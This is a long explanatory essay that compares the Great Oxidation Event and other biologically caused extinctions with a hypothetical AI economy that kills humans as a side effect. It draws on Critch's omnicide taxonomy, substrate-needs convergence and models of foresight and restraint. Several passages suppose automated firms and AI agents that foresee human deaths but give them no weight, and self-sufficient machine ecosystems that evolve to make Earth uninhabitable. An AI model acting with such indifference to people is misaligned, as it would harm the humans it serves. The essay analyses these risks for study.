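# Is Blind Evolution a Fair Model for AI Economic Agents That Can Plan Ahead?

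## What is the comparison between ancient extinctions and an AI economy?

More than once in Earth's history, one group of organisms has changed the planet so much that others died off. The best-known case is the Great Oxidation Event, the lasting rise of oxygen in the air that began about 2.4 billion years ago. Cyanobacteria, single-celled organisms that live on sunlight, water and carbon dioxide, gave off oxygen as waste, which poisoned organisms that had evolved without it. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) treat this episode and later extinctions as a precedent. They reason that if bacteria could do this without intending to, an economy run by machines could perhaps make the planet unlivable for humans as a by-product of growth.

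An AI economy is a large number of AI agents (programs that pursue a task by choosing their own actions) and automated firms that produce, trade and build, with no single one in control. Side-effect extinction is the death of all humans as a by-product of activity that aims at something else. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, use a slightly wider category, the death of all or almost all humans, and sort the ways AI might lead to it by who, if anyone, means to kill. In four of their five categories, the killing is deliberate, by states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. The fifth is "unintentional omnicide", and their example is a machine economy that gradually crowds people out, which they offer as a possibility, not a forecast. In this example nobody intends the deaths, but many of those involved foresee them and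 accept them as an inevitable side effect of industrial progress.

In the strongest form of the comparison, a newcomer finds a way of making a living that beats the existing ones. As it multiplies, it gives off more waste or uses up more of something that others need. The environment changes beyond what the older inhabitants can tolerate, and they die, though nothing aimed to kill them. These steps still follow from one another if automated firms take the place of the bacteria, and heat, pollution or the loss of farmland takes the place of the oxygen.

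This version avoids the common objection that a machine would have no motive for killing anyone, because cyanobacteria had no motives either. They did their damage because they were good at photosynthesis. *Sustainability and the Astrobiological Perspective* (2013) puts the increase in oxygen at a factor of at least 10,000. The damage can also harm whoever causes it. According to *What doesn't kill Gaia makes her stronger* (2024), living things often take part in feedback loops that speed up an extinction, and some species have made conditions worse for themselves.

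### Who has drawn it, and for what purpose

Several writers who cite the oxygen event are not discussing an AI economy. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), uses it to defend the much-mocked idea of "grey goo", a hypothetical swarm of tiny machines that copy themselves out of whatever matter they find until little else is left. He argues that something like this has happened at least twice on Earth, at the origin of life and again when oxygen rose. Grey goo is on his list of routes to catastrophe, along with easily built nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, and he thinks the list is worrying even for someone who sets superintelligent AI aside. His point is about self-replicating machines, and he does not make the further argument needed to apply it to an economy of firms, prices and trade.

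The novelist Hugh Howey, in *The Virus*, comes closer to the idea of a disaster without a villain. After watching early AI agents such as AutoGPT, he predicts that code which copies and varies itself will one day clog and ruin the world's computer networks, as oxygen ruined the world of the anaerobes. In his scenario the internet dies, and he mentions the loss of human lives only as a possibility.

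Other writers focus on what people do to the planet. *Sustainability and the Astrobiological Perspective* compares man-made climate change to the oxygen event, as another case of life altering an atmosphere. In *The Grass of the Universe* (2024), the philosopher Lukáš Likavčan treats exponential growth as a dead end for the global economy because it depletes limited resources. Likavčan starts from the question of why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. One proposed answer is that civilisations wreck their planets through exponential growth before they can spread.

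The fossil record also contains a precedent involving humans. In *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, the forum user kpurens points out that extinctions followed suddenly and with little delay when humans arrived on one continent after another, and that the losses were mainly large mammals that would have competed with people directly or indirectly. kpurens considers climate and disease as alternative causes and rejects them. Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside humans, lost the fewest. The post doesn't mention oxygen or AI economies, and the extinctions it describes involved competition, not a waste product. But humans are a better model for AI than the bacteria in one respect, because they could think ahead, at least to some extent.

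The theory closest to the full claim that a self-sufficient population of machines would ruin the planet for everything else is called substrate-needs convergence. WillPetillo (2024) summarises it in *Substrate Needs Convergence*. Artificial general intelligence would, on this theory, change gradually under strong evolutionary pressure to expand itself, and in the long run would make the Earth uninhabitable for biological life. The theory is meant to apply to any self-sufficient machine ecosystem that persists, however carefully people design it. No precedent could establish a claim this strong, so its support has to come from the proposed mechanism.

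### What a precedent can establish

Readers can easily take the comparison to mean that extinction as a side effect is possible, that it is likely, and that it would happen in a certain way. These three claims need different evidence.

*Sustainability and the Astrobiological Perspective* states that "in at least one instance" life has significantly altered the chemistry of a planet's atmosphere. That instance is strong evidence that a by-product can change a whole planet, and that mass death can happen without anyone wanting it. The comparison with an AI economy is incomplete, though, because microbes could not build shelters, grow food indoors or shut down the source of the poison, and humans can at least try.

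The precedents are almost useless for estimating likelihood. Nielsen's two cases, spread over roughly four billion years of life, give a rate of one event every two billion years, or about a one in 20 million chance per century. But large mammals suffered heavy losses on most of the continents that humans reached, which suggests a high risk to a species that meets a more capable competitor. These estimates differ by a factor of millions because the result depends on which past cases an AI economy resembles. In *AI Reference Classes*, a document about which past cases might help in estimating AI risk, Freitas Groff (2023) gives a reason to distrust such analogies altogether, which is that the biological causes of extinction may differ from the causes that AI would bring.

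People can put high odds on side-effect extinction for reasons that have nothing to do with cyanobacteria. In *my theory of change for working in ai healthtech*, Critch puts a 44 percent probability on enough industries being gradually automated in the 2030s to sustain an economy without people, with the last humans dying in the 2040s. Whether 44 percent is reasonable depends on what one believes about automation and politics.

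Writers have drawn opposite lessons from the same history about how quickly change would come. Howey describes an explosive takeover. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* points out that redwoods and whales did not suddenly appear once oxygen levels were high enough for large organisms, because complex structures take a long time to evolve. It concludes that change is incremental and that humans should try to stay economically relevant in the meantime. Applying either pace to machines requires an argument, since a firm can copy a finished design in an afternoon and a bacterium can't design anything.

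### Blind selection and foresight

Cyanobacteria got their abilities through natural selection, in which a population changes because some inherited variants leave more copies than others. In a 1970 paper on the units of selection, the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the process to three conditions: individuals vary, the variants differ in how many offspring they leave, and offspring tend to inherit whatever makes the difference. These conditions don't require genes or cells, so programs that copy themselves with variations could meet them too.

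A small example shows how much such a process can do, and what it leaves out. Suppose that a population contains two variants, A and B, and that each A leaves 1 percent more copies than each B. After $t$ generations the ratio of As to Bs has grown by a factor of $1.01^t$, which comes to about 21,000 after a thousand generations. Now let the As give off a poison that halves the number of offspring for both variants alike. The ratio of their growth rates is

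$$\frac{1.01 \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{1 \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = 1.01,$$

exactly as before. The As go on replacing the Bs at the same pace while the whole population may be collapsing. And if the poison kills only some other species, it never enters the calculation at all (unless the As happened to depend on that species more than the Bs did).

Selection is blind in the sense that it produces results without representing them in advance. Nothing in the population represents the coming oxygen in the way that a forecast represents tomorrow's rain. Foresight is the ability to predict the consequences of possible actions and use those predictions to choose among them. It requires both prediction and choice, so a weather station that predicts a flood and does nothing lacks foresight, as does an animal that happens to run uphill. Antikythera's *Planetary Sapience & Planetary Stupidity*, a lecture on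 how people came to think about the planet's future, compares foresight to what psychologists call mental time travel. Foresight lets people anticipate a risk and avoid it, whereas earlier life changed the planet "blindly".

However, a process can be blind even when its members can plan, as human evolution was. *the convergent dynamic we missed*, a post in defence of substrate-needs convergence, applies the same distinction to machines. Inside an AI system, optimisation works towards explicit goals through intermediate steps that the system represents. Selection from outside favours whichever components persist and spread, so it serves needs that nobody wrote down as a goal. One objection in the discussion of the post is that intelligent engineering already works much faster than selection. If so, deliberate design might determine what the machines are like before selection has much effect.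 Still, even if each AI agent can plan, it doesn't follow that anybody is steering the economy they make up.

### When foresight prevents a harm

Foresight prevents a harm only if the agent predicts the harm, has a reason to avoid it, and can act on that reason and stay competitive. For example, an automated chemical firm's cheapest process might leak a gas that is harmless to machines but builds up in the air and eventually kills people.

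The firm might fail to predict this. Clever forecasters get such things badly wrong. The Antikythera lecture gives the example of the Belgian chemist Koene, who worked out in 1856 that the early Earth lacked free oxygen and that plants had supplied it. But Koene knew nothing of the greenhouse effect, went on to predict that falling carbon dioxide would freeze all life to death within about ten centuries, and urged cities to burn more sulphurous coal to disinfect the air. People usually correct errors of this kind after seeing the results, but extinction leaves no later generation to repair the damage, as the economist and politician Andrew Leigh stresses in the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026).

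The firm might instead predict the deaths accurately and have no reason to care. Indifference means giving no weight to an outcome, whether or not one foresees it. A better model of the atmosphere would let an indifferent firm know that it was killing people, but would not give it a reason to stop.

The last possibility is that the firm cares but can't afford to act. Suppose it makes a 3 percent profit on sales, and a clean process would cost 5 percent of sales. If it switches while its rivals keep the dirty process and the low price, it loses money on every sale until it closes. Its customers then buy from the rivals, whose process still leaks the gas.

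The whole test fits into two inequalities. Let $\Delta p$ be the reduction in the probability of the harm that the agent expects from its own restraint, $w$ the weight of that harm in the agent's goals (in money, say), $c$ the cost of restraint, and $m$ the largest loss the agent can bear and stay in business. A self-interested calculation then leads to restraint only when

$$\Delta p \cdot w > c \quad \text{and} \quad c \le m.$$

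An agent that never thinks of the gas treats $\Delta p$ as zero. For an indifferent agent, $w$ is zero, and the firm with the thin margin has $c > m$. Economies with many members add a further difficulty, because one firm among thousands can reduce the total leak only slightly. $\Delta p$ may therefore be tiny even for an agent that predicts everything correctly, and then $w$ has to be very large to make up for it.

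Leigh finds the same weakness in human economies. In the lecture's model, the probability of extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capability and falls with the stock of defences. Whoever builds dangerous capability gains profit or strategic advantage, but the benefits of defence spill over to rivals and to people not yet born, so private actors spend less on defence than would be good for everyone. Still, the people in the model would die in an extinction, so each has at least a selfish reason to want defences, which machines that can run an economy without humans might lack.

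## How did organisms without foresight transform the planet?

Cyanobacteria transformed the atmosphere without foresight, through steps that each follow from ordinary chemistry and growth. Geologists mostly agree on the steps but disagree by as much as a billion years about when the first one happened.

### How oxygen filled the air

Photosynthesis uses sunlight and a supply of electrons to turn carbon dioxide into living matter. The first photosynthetic microbes probably took their electrons from hydrogen and later from dissolved iron, which limited how much they could grow. The ancestors of today's cyanobacteria evolved a way to take electrons from water, which is almost everywhere, and splitting the water released oxygen as waste. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, points out that this ability evolved only once. Plants and algae got it by absorbing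 cyanobacteria, or cells that already contained them, into their own cells. Watson thinks its evolution may have been so unlikely that most planets with bacteria never get an oxygen atmosphere.

Estimates of when oxygen-producing photosynthesis began range from more than 3.5 billion to about 2.4 billion years ago. For the oldest dates, *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation* (Horne, Goldblatt and Kump, 2025) cites molecular clocks, which estimate a gene's age from differences between its living descendants. Isotopes and fossil microbial mats support a more cautious estimate of between 2.8 and 2.5 billion years ago. *Crystals Indicate Early Earth Was a “Sponge” for Oxygen* (Metcalfe, 2026) reports on a study of material trapped inside zircon crystals, which suggests that Earth's mantle was absorbing oxygen from cyanobacteria as early as 3.4 billion years ago.

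Trost, Gennis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* that oxygen production began with the Great Oxidation Event, not earlier. Several claims for earlier dates have lost their evidence. Organic molecules in rock 2.7 billion years old were contamination from younger rock, and supposed cyanobacteria from 3.5 billion years ago were lifeless structures from hot vents. Trost and colleagues placed the genes for oxygen-consuming enzymes on a dated family tree of microbes and found that the enzymes arose after the event. But they had assumed that the enzymes could be no older than the event, so the tree is weak evidence against small amounts of oxygen before it.

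If production did begin early, something must have removed the oxygen for hundreds of millions of years. *Decreasing extents of Archean serpentinization* (2021) lists the main candidates as hydrogen, methane and minerals containing iron, all of which react with oxygen. These sinks shrank as hydrogen escaped into space and volcanoes gave off gases that used up less oxygen. Kadoya, Catling and colleagues (2020), in *Mantle data imply a decline of oxidizable volcanic gases*, argue that the change in volcanic gases alone could have triggered the rise in oxygen.

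Horne and colleagues built a computer model of the planet's carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and phosphorus to find out what set the length of the delay. In the model, oxygen doesn't accumulate as soon as production exceeds the flow of volcanic gases. Microbes turn part of the dead matter into methane, and methane and oxygen destroy each other in the air. Without an ozone layer, ultraviolet light speeds up the destruction. The atmosphere stays almost free of oxygen until

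$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{r-\Delta C}} > 6\times 10^{8},$$

where $N$ is the net production of the world's photosynthetic life, $r$ is the flow of oxygen-consuming substances to the surface, and $\Delta C$ is the rate at which organic carbon accumulates in rock. All three are in moles of oxygen per year. To take a round figure, if $r-\Delta C$ were one trillion, then $N$ would have to exceed 600 trillion, so even production a hundred times larger than the sink would leave the air as it was. Once the threshold is crossed, ozone begins to form and shields the oxygen, which then lasts about a thousand times longer in the air. The level jumps.

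The model also showed that the earlier photosynthesis began, the longer oxygen took to rise, a result Horne and colleagues call counterintuitive. When photosynthesis began less than 3 billion years ago, oxygen rose almost at once. The longer delays came from a shortage of phosphorus, a nutrient that reaches the sea mainly through the weathering of continents. Early in Earth's history, little land had emerged, and the oxygen-free ocean trapped much of the available phosphorus in sediment. Organisms that split water at that stage soon ran short of phosphorus, and their production levelled off below the threshold. In runs where no organism could convert nitrogen gas into a usable nutrient, the air stayed without oxygen until fungi colonised the land about 750 million years ago.

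The model can produce a Great Oxidation Event whether cyanobacteria began releasing oxygen long before it or only shortly before, so it can't settle the dispute over when they began. It does suggest that the timing of the event depended heavily on rocks and nutrients. Cyanobacteria could have released oxygen for a billion years with almost no noticeable effect on the air, until the chemical reactions that had been absorbing it could no longer keep up.

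### The date and size of the rise

The rise in oxygen is much better documented. In air without ozone, ultraviolet light breaks up sulphur gases and leaves an unusual mixture of sulphur isotopes in the rocks. This mixture disappears once oxygen passes roughly a millionth of today's level. *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics* (2021) adds several independent signs. For instance, red, iron-stained sediments appear on land, and grains of a uranium mineral that can't survive in oxygenated water disappear from river sands.

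Alcott, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *A nutrient control on oxygenation dynamics during Earth’s Great Oxidation Episode*, date the whole episode to between about 2.43 and 2.06 billion years ago, and suggest that oxygen became permanent only around 2.22 billion years ago. A review by Wang and Li, described by Gough (2026) in *Earth's Atmosphere Took Three Deep Breaths of Oxygen*, dates it to 2.4 to 2.1 billion years ago. The sulphur evidence has a weakness, though, because old sulphur can weather out of one rock and end up in another. The signal may therefore have lingered for 100 million years or more after the air changed, according to *Globally asynchronous sulphur isotope signals require re-definition of the Great Oxidation Event* (2018).

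Estimates of the amount of oxygen vary more. Watson puts it at about 1 percent of the atmosphere, compared with 21 percent now. *Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event* (2025) gives a peak of 1 to 40 percent of today's level, followed by a collapse. Kasting and Ji (2025) argue in *Atmospheric oxygen and methane on the early Earth* that the level was about a tenth of today's for the long period afterwards.

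### Methane and ice

The young Sun was weaker than it is now, and greenhouse gases kept the oceans from freezing. Kasting and Ji estimate that methane warmed the early Earth by 6 to 12°C. Oxygen reacts with methane to form water and carbon dioxide, which traps less heat. The planet may therefore have lost much of its greenhouse warming when oxygen rose, and glaciers did spread, in some cases close to the equator. *Redox Dynamics of the Atmosphere and Oceans* (2025) counts at least three, and possibly four, global-scale glaciations in this period.

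Cyanobacteria may also have caused the ice by accident, but that link is less certain than their link to the oxygen. Researchers have struggled to establish whether the oxygen or the ice came first. Watson reads recent work as favouring the oxygen, while *Redox Dynamics of the Atmosphere and Oceans* still describes the causes as obscure. Kasting and Ji think methane may have dropped much earlier, soon after water-splitting photosynthesis began, which would have left less of it to lose. According to *Extreme sensitivity in Snowball Earth formation to mountains on PaleoProterozoic supercontinents* (2019), a continent was also splitting apart and exposing fresh volcanic rock, whose weathering would have cooled the planet too.

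The ice in turn affected the oxygen. Alcott and colleagues analysed a South African drill core that covers the aftermath of the last widespread glaciation. They infer that melting ice washed a pulse of phosphorus into the sea, which greatly increased photosynthesis and raised oxygen levels. The oxygen then weathered the continents and sent sulphate into the water, which released more phosphorus from the seabed. When the sulphate ran low, iron minerals trapped the phosphorus again and oxygen fell. By this account, the air alternated between having oxygen and having almost none, and the reversals happened because nutrients ran out, without any organism having to respond to the damage.

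### Was there a mass extinction?

Popular accounts describe the rise of oxygen as a mass poisoning. Algeo and Shen (2023) agree in *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*, but concede that the evidence of extinction among the microbes of the time is "scant". For later extinctions, palaeontologists can count the kinds of shell that disappear from the rocks. Microbes leave few interpretable fossils, as Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues (2025) note in *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres*. Nobody can therefore give a percentage of species lost to oxygen.

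The case for an extinction rests on inference. Oxygen forms reactive by-products inside cells that wreck enzymes unless the cell has protection. Most life before the event consisted of anaerobes, organisms that live without oxygen, and many of them had no such protection. It would be surprising if a large rise in oxygen had killed none of them. Algeo and Shen call a mass extinction "highly likely" at one point and speculative at another, which seems fair given the evidence. *Macroevolutionary constraints on global microbial diversity* (2023) also describes the extinction of many lineages as likely, but spreads the change in the atmosphere over 400 million years, which is longer than vertebrates have lived on land.

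Isotopes in sulphate minerals suggest a different disaster, in which the biosphere shrank by more than 80 percent at the end of the event, when nutrients became scarce. This figure measures the amount of life and gives little indication of how many lineages ended. A loss that large must also have included many of the oxygen producers.

Many anaerobes survived. The deep ocean stayed largely free of oxygen for more than a billion years after the event, and anaerobes had a long time to adapt or retreat as the gas slowly spread. All known methane-producing microbes are still strict anaerobes. *Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* (2022) describes a sulphur-rich habitat where the communities living without oxygen are extremely diverse, much more so than those in water exposed to oxygen. This contrast fits the idea that oxygen drove older forms of life out of most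 of the surface, but it can't show how many lineages died out completely, because those left no descendants to sample.

The Great Oxidation Event is a weaker precedent for extinction as a side effect than its reputation suggests. Oxygen, a by-product of photosynthesis, drove anaerobes from the planet's surface and probably ended many lineages, but anaerobes as a group survive.

### Did the producers harm themselves?

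The damage to anaerobes was outsider harm, which falls on parties that did not help cause it. Oxygen may also have done shared harm, which is spread across all of its producers.

Tamanna, Boden and colleagues (2024), in *Early‐Branching Cyanobacteria Grow Faster and Upregulate Superoxide Dismutase Activity*, tested this with a strain of *Pseudanabaena*, from a branch of cyanobacteria older than the Great Oxidation Event. They grew it under three atmospheres: modern air, modern air with extra carbon dioxide, and nitrogen with the same extra carbon dioxide and no oxygen. The second was a control, since extra carbon dioxide might by itself speed up growth. The cultures without oxygen grew significantly faster than both others. They took 8 or 9 days to reach sampling density, compared with 12 or 13 for the control with equal carbon dioxide. They also stored more protein and glycogen.

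Tamanna and colleagues suggest that oxygen interferes with carbon dioxide capture because the enzyme responsible sometimes binds oxygen instead. The result comes from one living strain, whose ancestors have had over two billion years to adapt to oxygen. The experiment compared air containing no oxygen with air containing 21 percent, whereas the Great Oxidation Event probably raised oxygen to only a percent or two. The result makes shared harm plausible but doesn't show how large it was at the time.

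Oxygen could also have hurt its producers by disabling the enzyme that many cyanobacteria use to convert nitrogen gas into nutrients. Trost and colleagues argue that this happens once oxygen reaches about 2 percent of the air, and that it kept cyanobacteria from raising the level any further for well over a billion years. Kasting and Ji find about the same limit, but attribute it to rocks that used up more oxygen as the level rose.

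### Why selection could not stop it

If oxygen slowed down the organisms that made it, one might expect a cleaner strain to have replaced them. But as in the earlier example of variants A and B, a poison that hurts both alike doesn't slow the polluter's takeover, and this holds even when the harm gets worse as A spreads. Suppose that strain B grows at a rate $g$ per generation, that A grows faster by $s$, and that A's poison reduces the growth of both by a changing amount $h$. Then

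$$\frac{dA}{dt}=(g+s-h)A, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt}=(g-h)B.$$

However large $h$ becomes, it cancels out of the ratio of A to B, which grows at the rate $s$:

$$\frac{A(t)}{B(t)}=\frac{A(0)}{B(0)}\,e^{st}.$$

If $s=0.01$ and A starts as one cell in a million, A makes up half the population after about 1,400 generations, when $e^{0.01t}$ reaches a million. It reaches 99 percent fewer than 500 generations later.

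Let $g$ be 0.02 and let $h$ be 0.05 times A's share of the population. While nearly all the cells are B, the population grows by about 2 percent per generation. Growth stops when A reaches half the population. When nearly all the cells are A, the population shrinks by 2 percent per generation and halves every 35 generations. Any remaining B cells would decline faster, by 3 percent per generation, because they lack A's advantage and are exposed to the same poison, even though they don't produce it.

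With one generation a week, strain A would take 27 years to grow from one in a million to half of the population. If the early dates for photosynthesis are right, oxygen took hundreds of millions of years to build up in the air. Competition between two such strains would have ended long before the atmosphere changed, so the eventual harm could not have affected which strain won.

The cancellation requires the poison to harm both strains equally, so it fails when the poison stays near the cells that release it. If A suffers an additional loss $d$ from its own waste, the ratio of A to B changes as $e^{(s-d)t}$. With $d$ at 0.015 and $s$ still at 0.01, A declines by about half a percent per generation relative to B. Something like this could happen in microbial mats, where oxygen may have exceeded the level in today's air, according to Tamanna and colleagues. In their unstirred cultures, the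 water around cells grown under only nitrogen and carbon dioxide held about as much oxygen by day as the water around cells grown under modern air, because the cells were making it themselves.

Selection can act on local harm, but the result needn't be less pollution. A cell that splits water can't avoid making oxygen, so it can only cut the waste by growing less. Protecting itself may well reduce its growth less. Cyanobacteria have enzymes that neutralise superoxide, one of the damaging by-products of oxygen, and genetic dating puts the first of these before the Great Oxidation Event. If A is better protected than B, oxygen harms B more and so helps A compete, although nothing designed it to. The harm again fails to cancel out, but now in A's favour, and A's share grows faster than $e^{st}$.

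Selection could also favour the clean strain if the two lived in many separate ponds, each with its own air. Ponds full of A would die out, and cells from the clean ponds could recolonise them. But the Earth has one atmosphere, so a clean strain has no separate air in which to survive until A dies out.

The ceiling that Trost and colleagues propose also fits the model. When oxygen cuts off the nitrogen supply of all cyanobacteria alike, it raises $h$ and leaves $s$ unchanged. This limits total pollution without favouring cells that pollute less. They also think that oxygen-consuming microbes spread later and eventually balanced oxygen production. Those microbes removed the waste because they could get energy from it.

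### Land plants and methane microbes

Land plants may have done something similar in the Late Devonian, when marine life suffered two main waves of extinction, about 372 and 359 million years ago. Under the hypothesis that Algeo and Shen favour, plants with larger roots spread over the continents and broke up rock, which released nutrients into rivers. The nutrients fed huge blooms of algae in the sea. The decaying algae used up the oxygen in the water, and the burial of so much carbon lowered carbon dioxide levels and cooled the climate. Deeper roots helped the plants, but the extinctions mostly affected tropical sea creatures.

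Other researchers blame volcanoes. Algeo and Shen reply that the known eruptions of that age were modest and poorly dated, and that big eruptions release carbon and warm the planet, whereas Devonian rocks record carbon burial and cooling. This is a good argument against volcanoes but weaker support for the plant hypothesis, because nobody has found an important new plant group appearing just before the first wave, and studies disagree about whether weathering increased then. Algeo has also defended the plant hypothesis since the 1990s, so he is assessing the evidence as an advocate.

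The worst extinction in the fossil record happened at the end of the Permian, about 252 million years ago. In 2014 the geophysicist Daniel Rothman and colleagues proposed that methane-producing microbes played a large part in it. In their account, one group, *Methanosarcina*, had acquired genes that let it feed on acetate, a product of decay that had accumulated in marine sediment. The microbes multiplied and released a burst of methane, which warmed the planet and disrupted the ocean's chemistry. As evidence, Rothman's team noted that carbon entered the ocean at an accelerating rate, as expected of a growing population. They also dated the gene transfer to roughly the time of the extinction, though with an uncertainty of tens of millions of years.

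Most accounts attribute the Permian extinction mainly to the Siberian Traps, an enormous series of volcanic eruptions. Algeo and Shen consider the connection unambiguous and note that the warming may have exceeded 10°C. Even in Rothman's version, the microbes depended on the volcanoes for the nickel they need to make methane. A microbial bloom is also hard to interpret, since microbes can flourish because other organisms have died. Luo, Liu and Yang (2023), in *Microbes in mass extinction*, observe that microbes proliferated in many extinctions of animals, and consider it unsettled whether they made matters worse or better. The Permian case therefore adds little to the precedent for organisms without foresight transforming the planet.

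### Does life tend to do this?

The palaeontologist Peter Ward thinks these episodes form a pattern. In *The Medea Hypothesis* (2009), named after the mother in Greek myth who kills her children, he argues that life is self-destructive and that microbes have repeatedly pushed the planet back towards a state where little else can live. He was arguing against the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their environment together keep the Earth habitable.

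Algeo and Shen's geological work partly supports Ward. They think that nearly every major innovation in the history of life probably caused a mass extinction, and that researchers underrate biological causes because the older extinctions affected microbes and left few traces. The evidence is better for the five best-known animal extinctions, and even Algeo and Shen attribute most of these to non-biological causes. They link two to volcanic eruptions, one to an asteroid and the other two to the spread of land plants.

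Whether an episode counts as self-destruction also depends on which organisms one considers. Oxygen was a catastrophe for many anaerobes, but Watson describes it as an essential precondition for eukaryotes, the organisms with complex cells, which include animals and plants. So without that oxygen, there would have been no multicellular life.

Donoghue and colleagues describe an idea at odds with the Medea hypothesis. Natural selection may act on whole nutrient cycles as well as on organisms, because efficient and stable sets of interactions persist while others break down. If that is right, biospheres should become more resilient over time. This kind of selection can work on a planet with a single atmosphere because it doesn't require competition between planets, only that some sets of interactions last longer than others. But it can favour stable sets only after unstable ones have failed,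 so it doesn't protect the organisms alive during the failure. Donoghue and colleagues call the idea that biospheres inevitably evolve towards stability the most controversial of all. They also report a genetic study of early metabolism whose results fit more than one theory of how biospheres evolve.

Life's four billion years of survival are weaker evidence against Ward than they appear, because no one would be around to study the record on a planet where life had wiped itself out. Any observers will find that life survived on their planet, whether such survival is common or extremely rare. The fossil record can therefore show that organisms sometimes wreck the conditions others depend on, but it is a poor guide to how often they destroy all life.

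Ward treats man-made climate change as the latest episode of this pattern, which means that a species able to predict the harm can still cause it. But he is less pessimistic about intelligent life, which he thinks might eventually prevent such episodes.

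## What changes when the transformation takes years instead of millions of years?

A cyanobacterium divides within hours or days, while oxygen took many millions of years to build up in the air, so no cell lived through both the cause and the effect. Foresight would hardly have helped, because planners usually discount the future, giving a harm less weight the further away it is. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a harm keeps 74 percent of its weight if it is ten years off and 5 percent if it is a century off. If it is a million years off, its weight is a decimal point followed by more than 12,000 zeros. A planner who discounted at that rate would have gone on making oxygen even with a perfect model of the atmosphere.

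If a machine economy made the planet unlivable within twenty years, many of the firms responsible would still be in business. The harm would fall within the period their investment plans already cover, so an agent that gives it any weight would have some reason to hold back. But the human victims would be worse off, because they would have only twenty years to respond, far less time than anaerobes had to adapt or retreat into places without oxygen.

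### Rate and size in the geological record

The palaeontologist Norman Newell blamed extinction partly on a "failure of the evolutionary process to keep pace with changing conditions". Rothman (2017), in *Thresholds of catastrophe in the Earth system*, put numbers on this idea for carbon entering the ocean. (He also proposed the microbial explanation of the Permian extinction.) Let $M$ be the added carbon as a fraction of the carbon already in the ocean, and $t$ the time over which it arrives. Rothman's hypothesis is that mass extinction follows when

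$$M > M_c \ \text{ for } t \ll t_x, \qquad M > r_c\,t \ \text{ for } t \gg t_x,$$

where $M_c$ is a critical size, $r_c$ a critical rate, and $t_x$ the time that separates fast changes from slow ones, about 10,000 years in today's ocean. The two limits meet at $t_x$, so $M_c = r_c t_x$.

The ocean can neutralise added carbon, largely by dissolving carbonate sediment on the seabed, but this takes thousands of years. When carbon is added over a much longer period, the ocean neutralises it as it arrives, so the danger depends on how fast it is added. Over a much shorter period, little of it has been neutralised, and the total amount added determines the danger.

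Rothman calculated the critical rate by supposing that all the organic carbon normally buried in rock returned to the ocean instead. For the modern ocean, this works out to an average of about 31 million tonnes of carbon a year. Over 10,000 years, that gives a critical size of about 310 billion tonnes, plus or minus half. People had already added about 155 billion tonnes to the ocean when he wrote, and the average projections he used for 2100 ranged from just below the critical size to 74 percent above it.

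Rothman compared the limit with 31 disturbances of the carbon cycle over the past 542 million years. Eight clearly exceeded it, and four of those eight coincided with one of the five great extinctions of marine animals. Of the 23 others, only one did, in the Late Devonian. Disturbances beyond the limit have therefore been much more dangerous than the rest, but half of them caused no mass extinction. Rothman suggests that the four without a mass extinction may have involved methane, in which case the isotopes in the rocks exaggerate their size. He may be right, but he applies this correction only to the cases that don't fit. It is also unclear whether the disturbances came before the extinctions. An asteroid set off the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, and the mass death may then have upset the carbon cycle, which Rothman's account allows.

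In a later version of the model, described by MIT News, carbon added beyond the threshold sets off feedbacks that sharply acidify the ocean, and recovery takes tens of thousands of years. Gandhi, Lockwood and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the response of the marine carbon cycle to extreme CO2 injection*, used Rothman's equations to test whether timing matters when the total amount of carbon stays the same. For a single release, the amount needed to set off a large disturbance depended on how long the release lasted, but not on whether it was steady or tailed off. For a series of volcanic pulses, the same total could produce very different numbers of disturbances, and intermediate spacing between pulses produced the most. *Tipping mechanisms in a carbon cycle model* (2024) examines whether a fast enough change could tip the system even below Rothman's threshold. These studies explore his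 model, so they can't independently confirm that the real ocean has such a threshold.

Environmental Health News' *Human-driven carbon surge could mimic ancient extinctions* reports Rothman's simpler message that the rate of emissions matters more than the total. His 2017 equations support this for changes lasting much longer than 10,000 years. On shorter timescales, the ocean's threshold is the same whether a given amount of carbon arrives over ten years or a hundred. Timing matters more for the air. *Deep CO2 in the end-Triassic Central Atlantic Magmatic Province*, a study of the eruptions linked to another mass extinction, notes that faster release produces a higher peak of carbon dioxide and more severe effects.

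During the worst known extinction, carbon appears to have entered the atmosphere more slowly than it does today, but it did so for thousands of years. *Massive and rapid predominantly volcanic CO2 emission during the end-Permian mass extinction* estimates that the largest pulse averaged 2.6 billion tonnes of carbon a year for 8,300 years, with a peak of 4.5 billion. An earlier study had put the peak at only 0.7 billion. People now emit about 10 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels, and at that rate it would take over 2,000 years to match the pulse's total of more than 21,000 billion tonnes.

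### Adapting to a moving target

Speed has a more direct effect on the victims. Arnscheidt and Rothman (2022), in *Rate-induced collapse in evolutionary systems*, modelled a population with one inherited trait, which might be the temperature at which its members grow best. The environment sets an ideal value $x^*$, and the population's average $x$ evolves towards it:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{x^*-x}{\tau}.$$

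Here $\tau$ is the time adaptation takes, which is 500 steps in the standard case. The population grows more slowly the further its trait lags behind the ideal, and it dies out if it falls below a minimum size.

Arnscheidt and Rothman then moved the ideal value from 5 to 8. When the move took 1,200 steps, the population shrank but then recovered. When it took 1,000 steps, the population died out, even though the new environment was the same and a population adapted to it would have done well. According to their equations, a sudden shift of just over 1.1 units is also fatal. The model has the same two regimes as Rothman's ocean, with a critical rate for changes slower than adaptation and a critical size for faster ones.

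A second model, which tracked individual organisms, behaved almost identically. *Rate-induced biosphere collapse in the Daisyworld model* (Arnscheidt and Alkhayuon, 2024) describes the same kind of collapse on an imaginary planet where daisies help regulate the temperature. If the planet heats or cools too fast, all the daisies die, even under conditions they could otherwise have survived. Arnscheidt told AIP Publishing that even without a very hard push, "if you push the system quickly enough, you can trigger a collapse."

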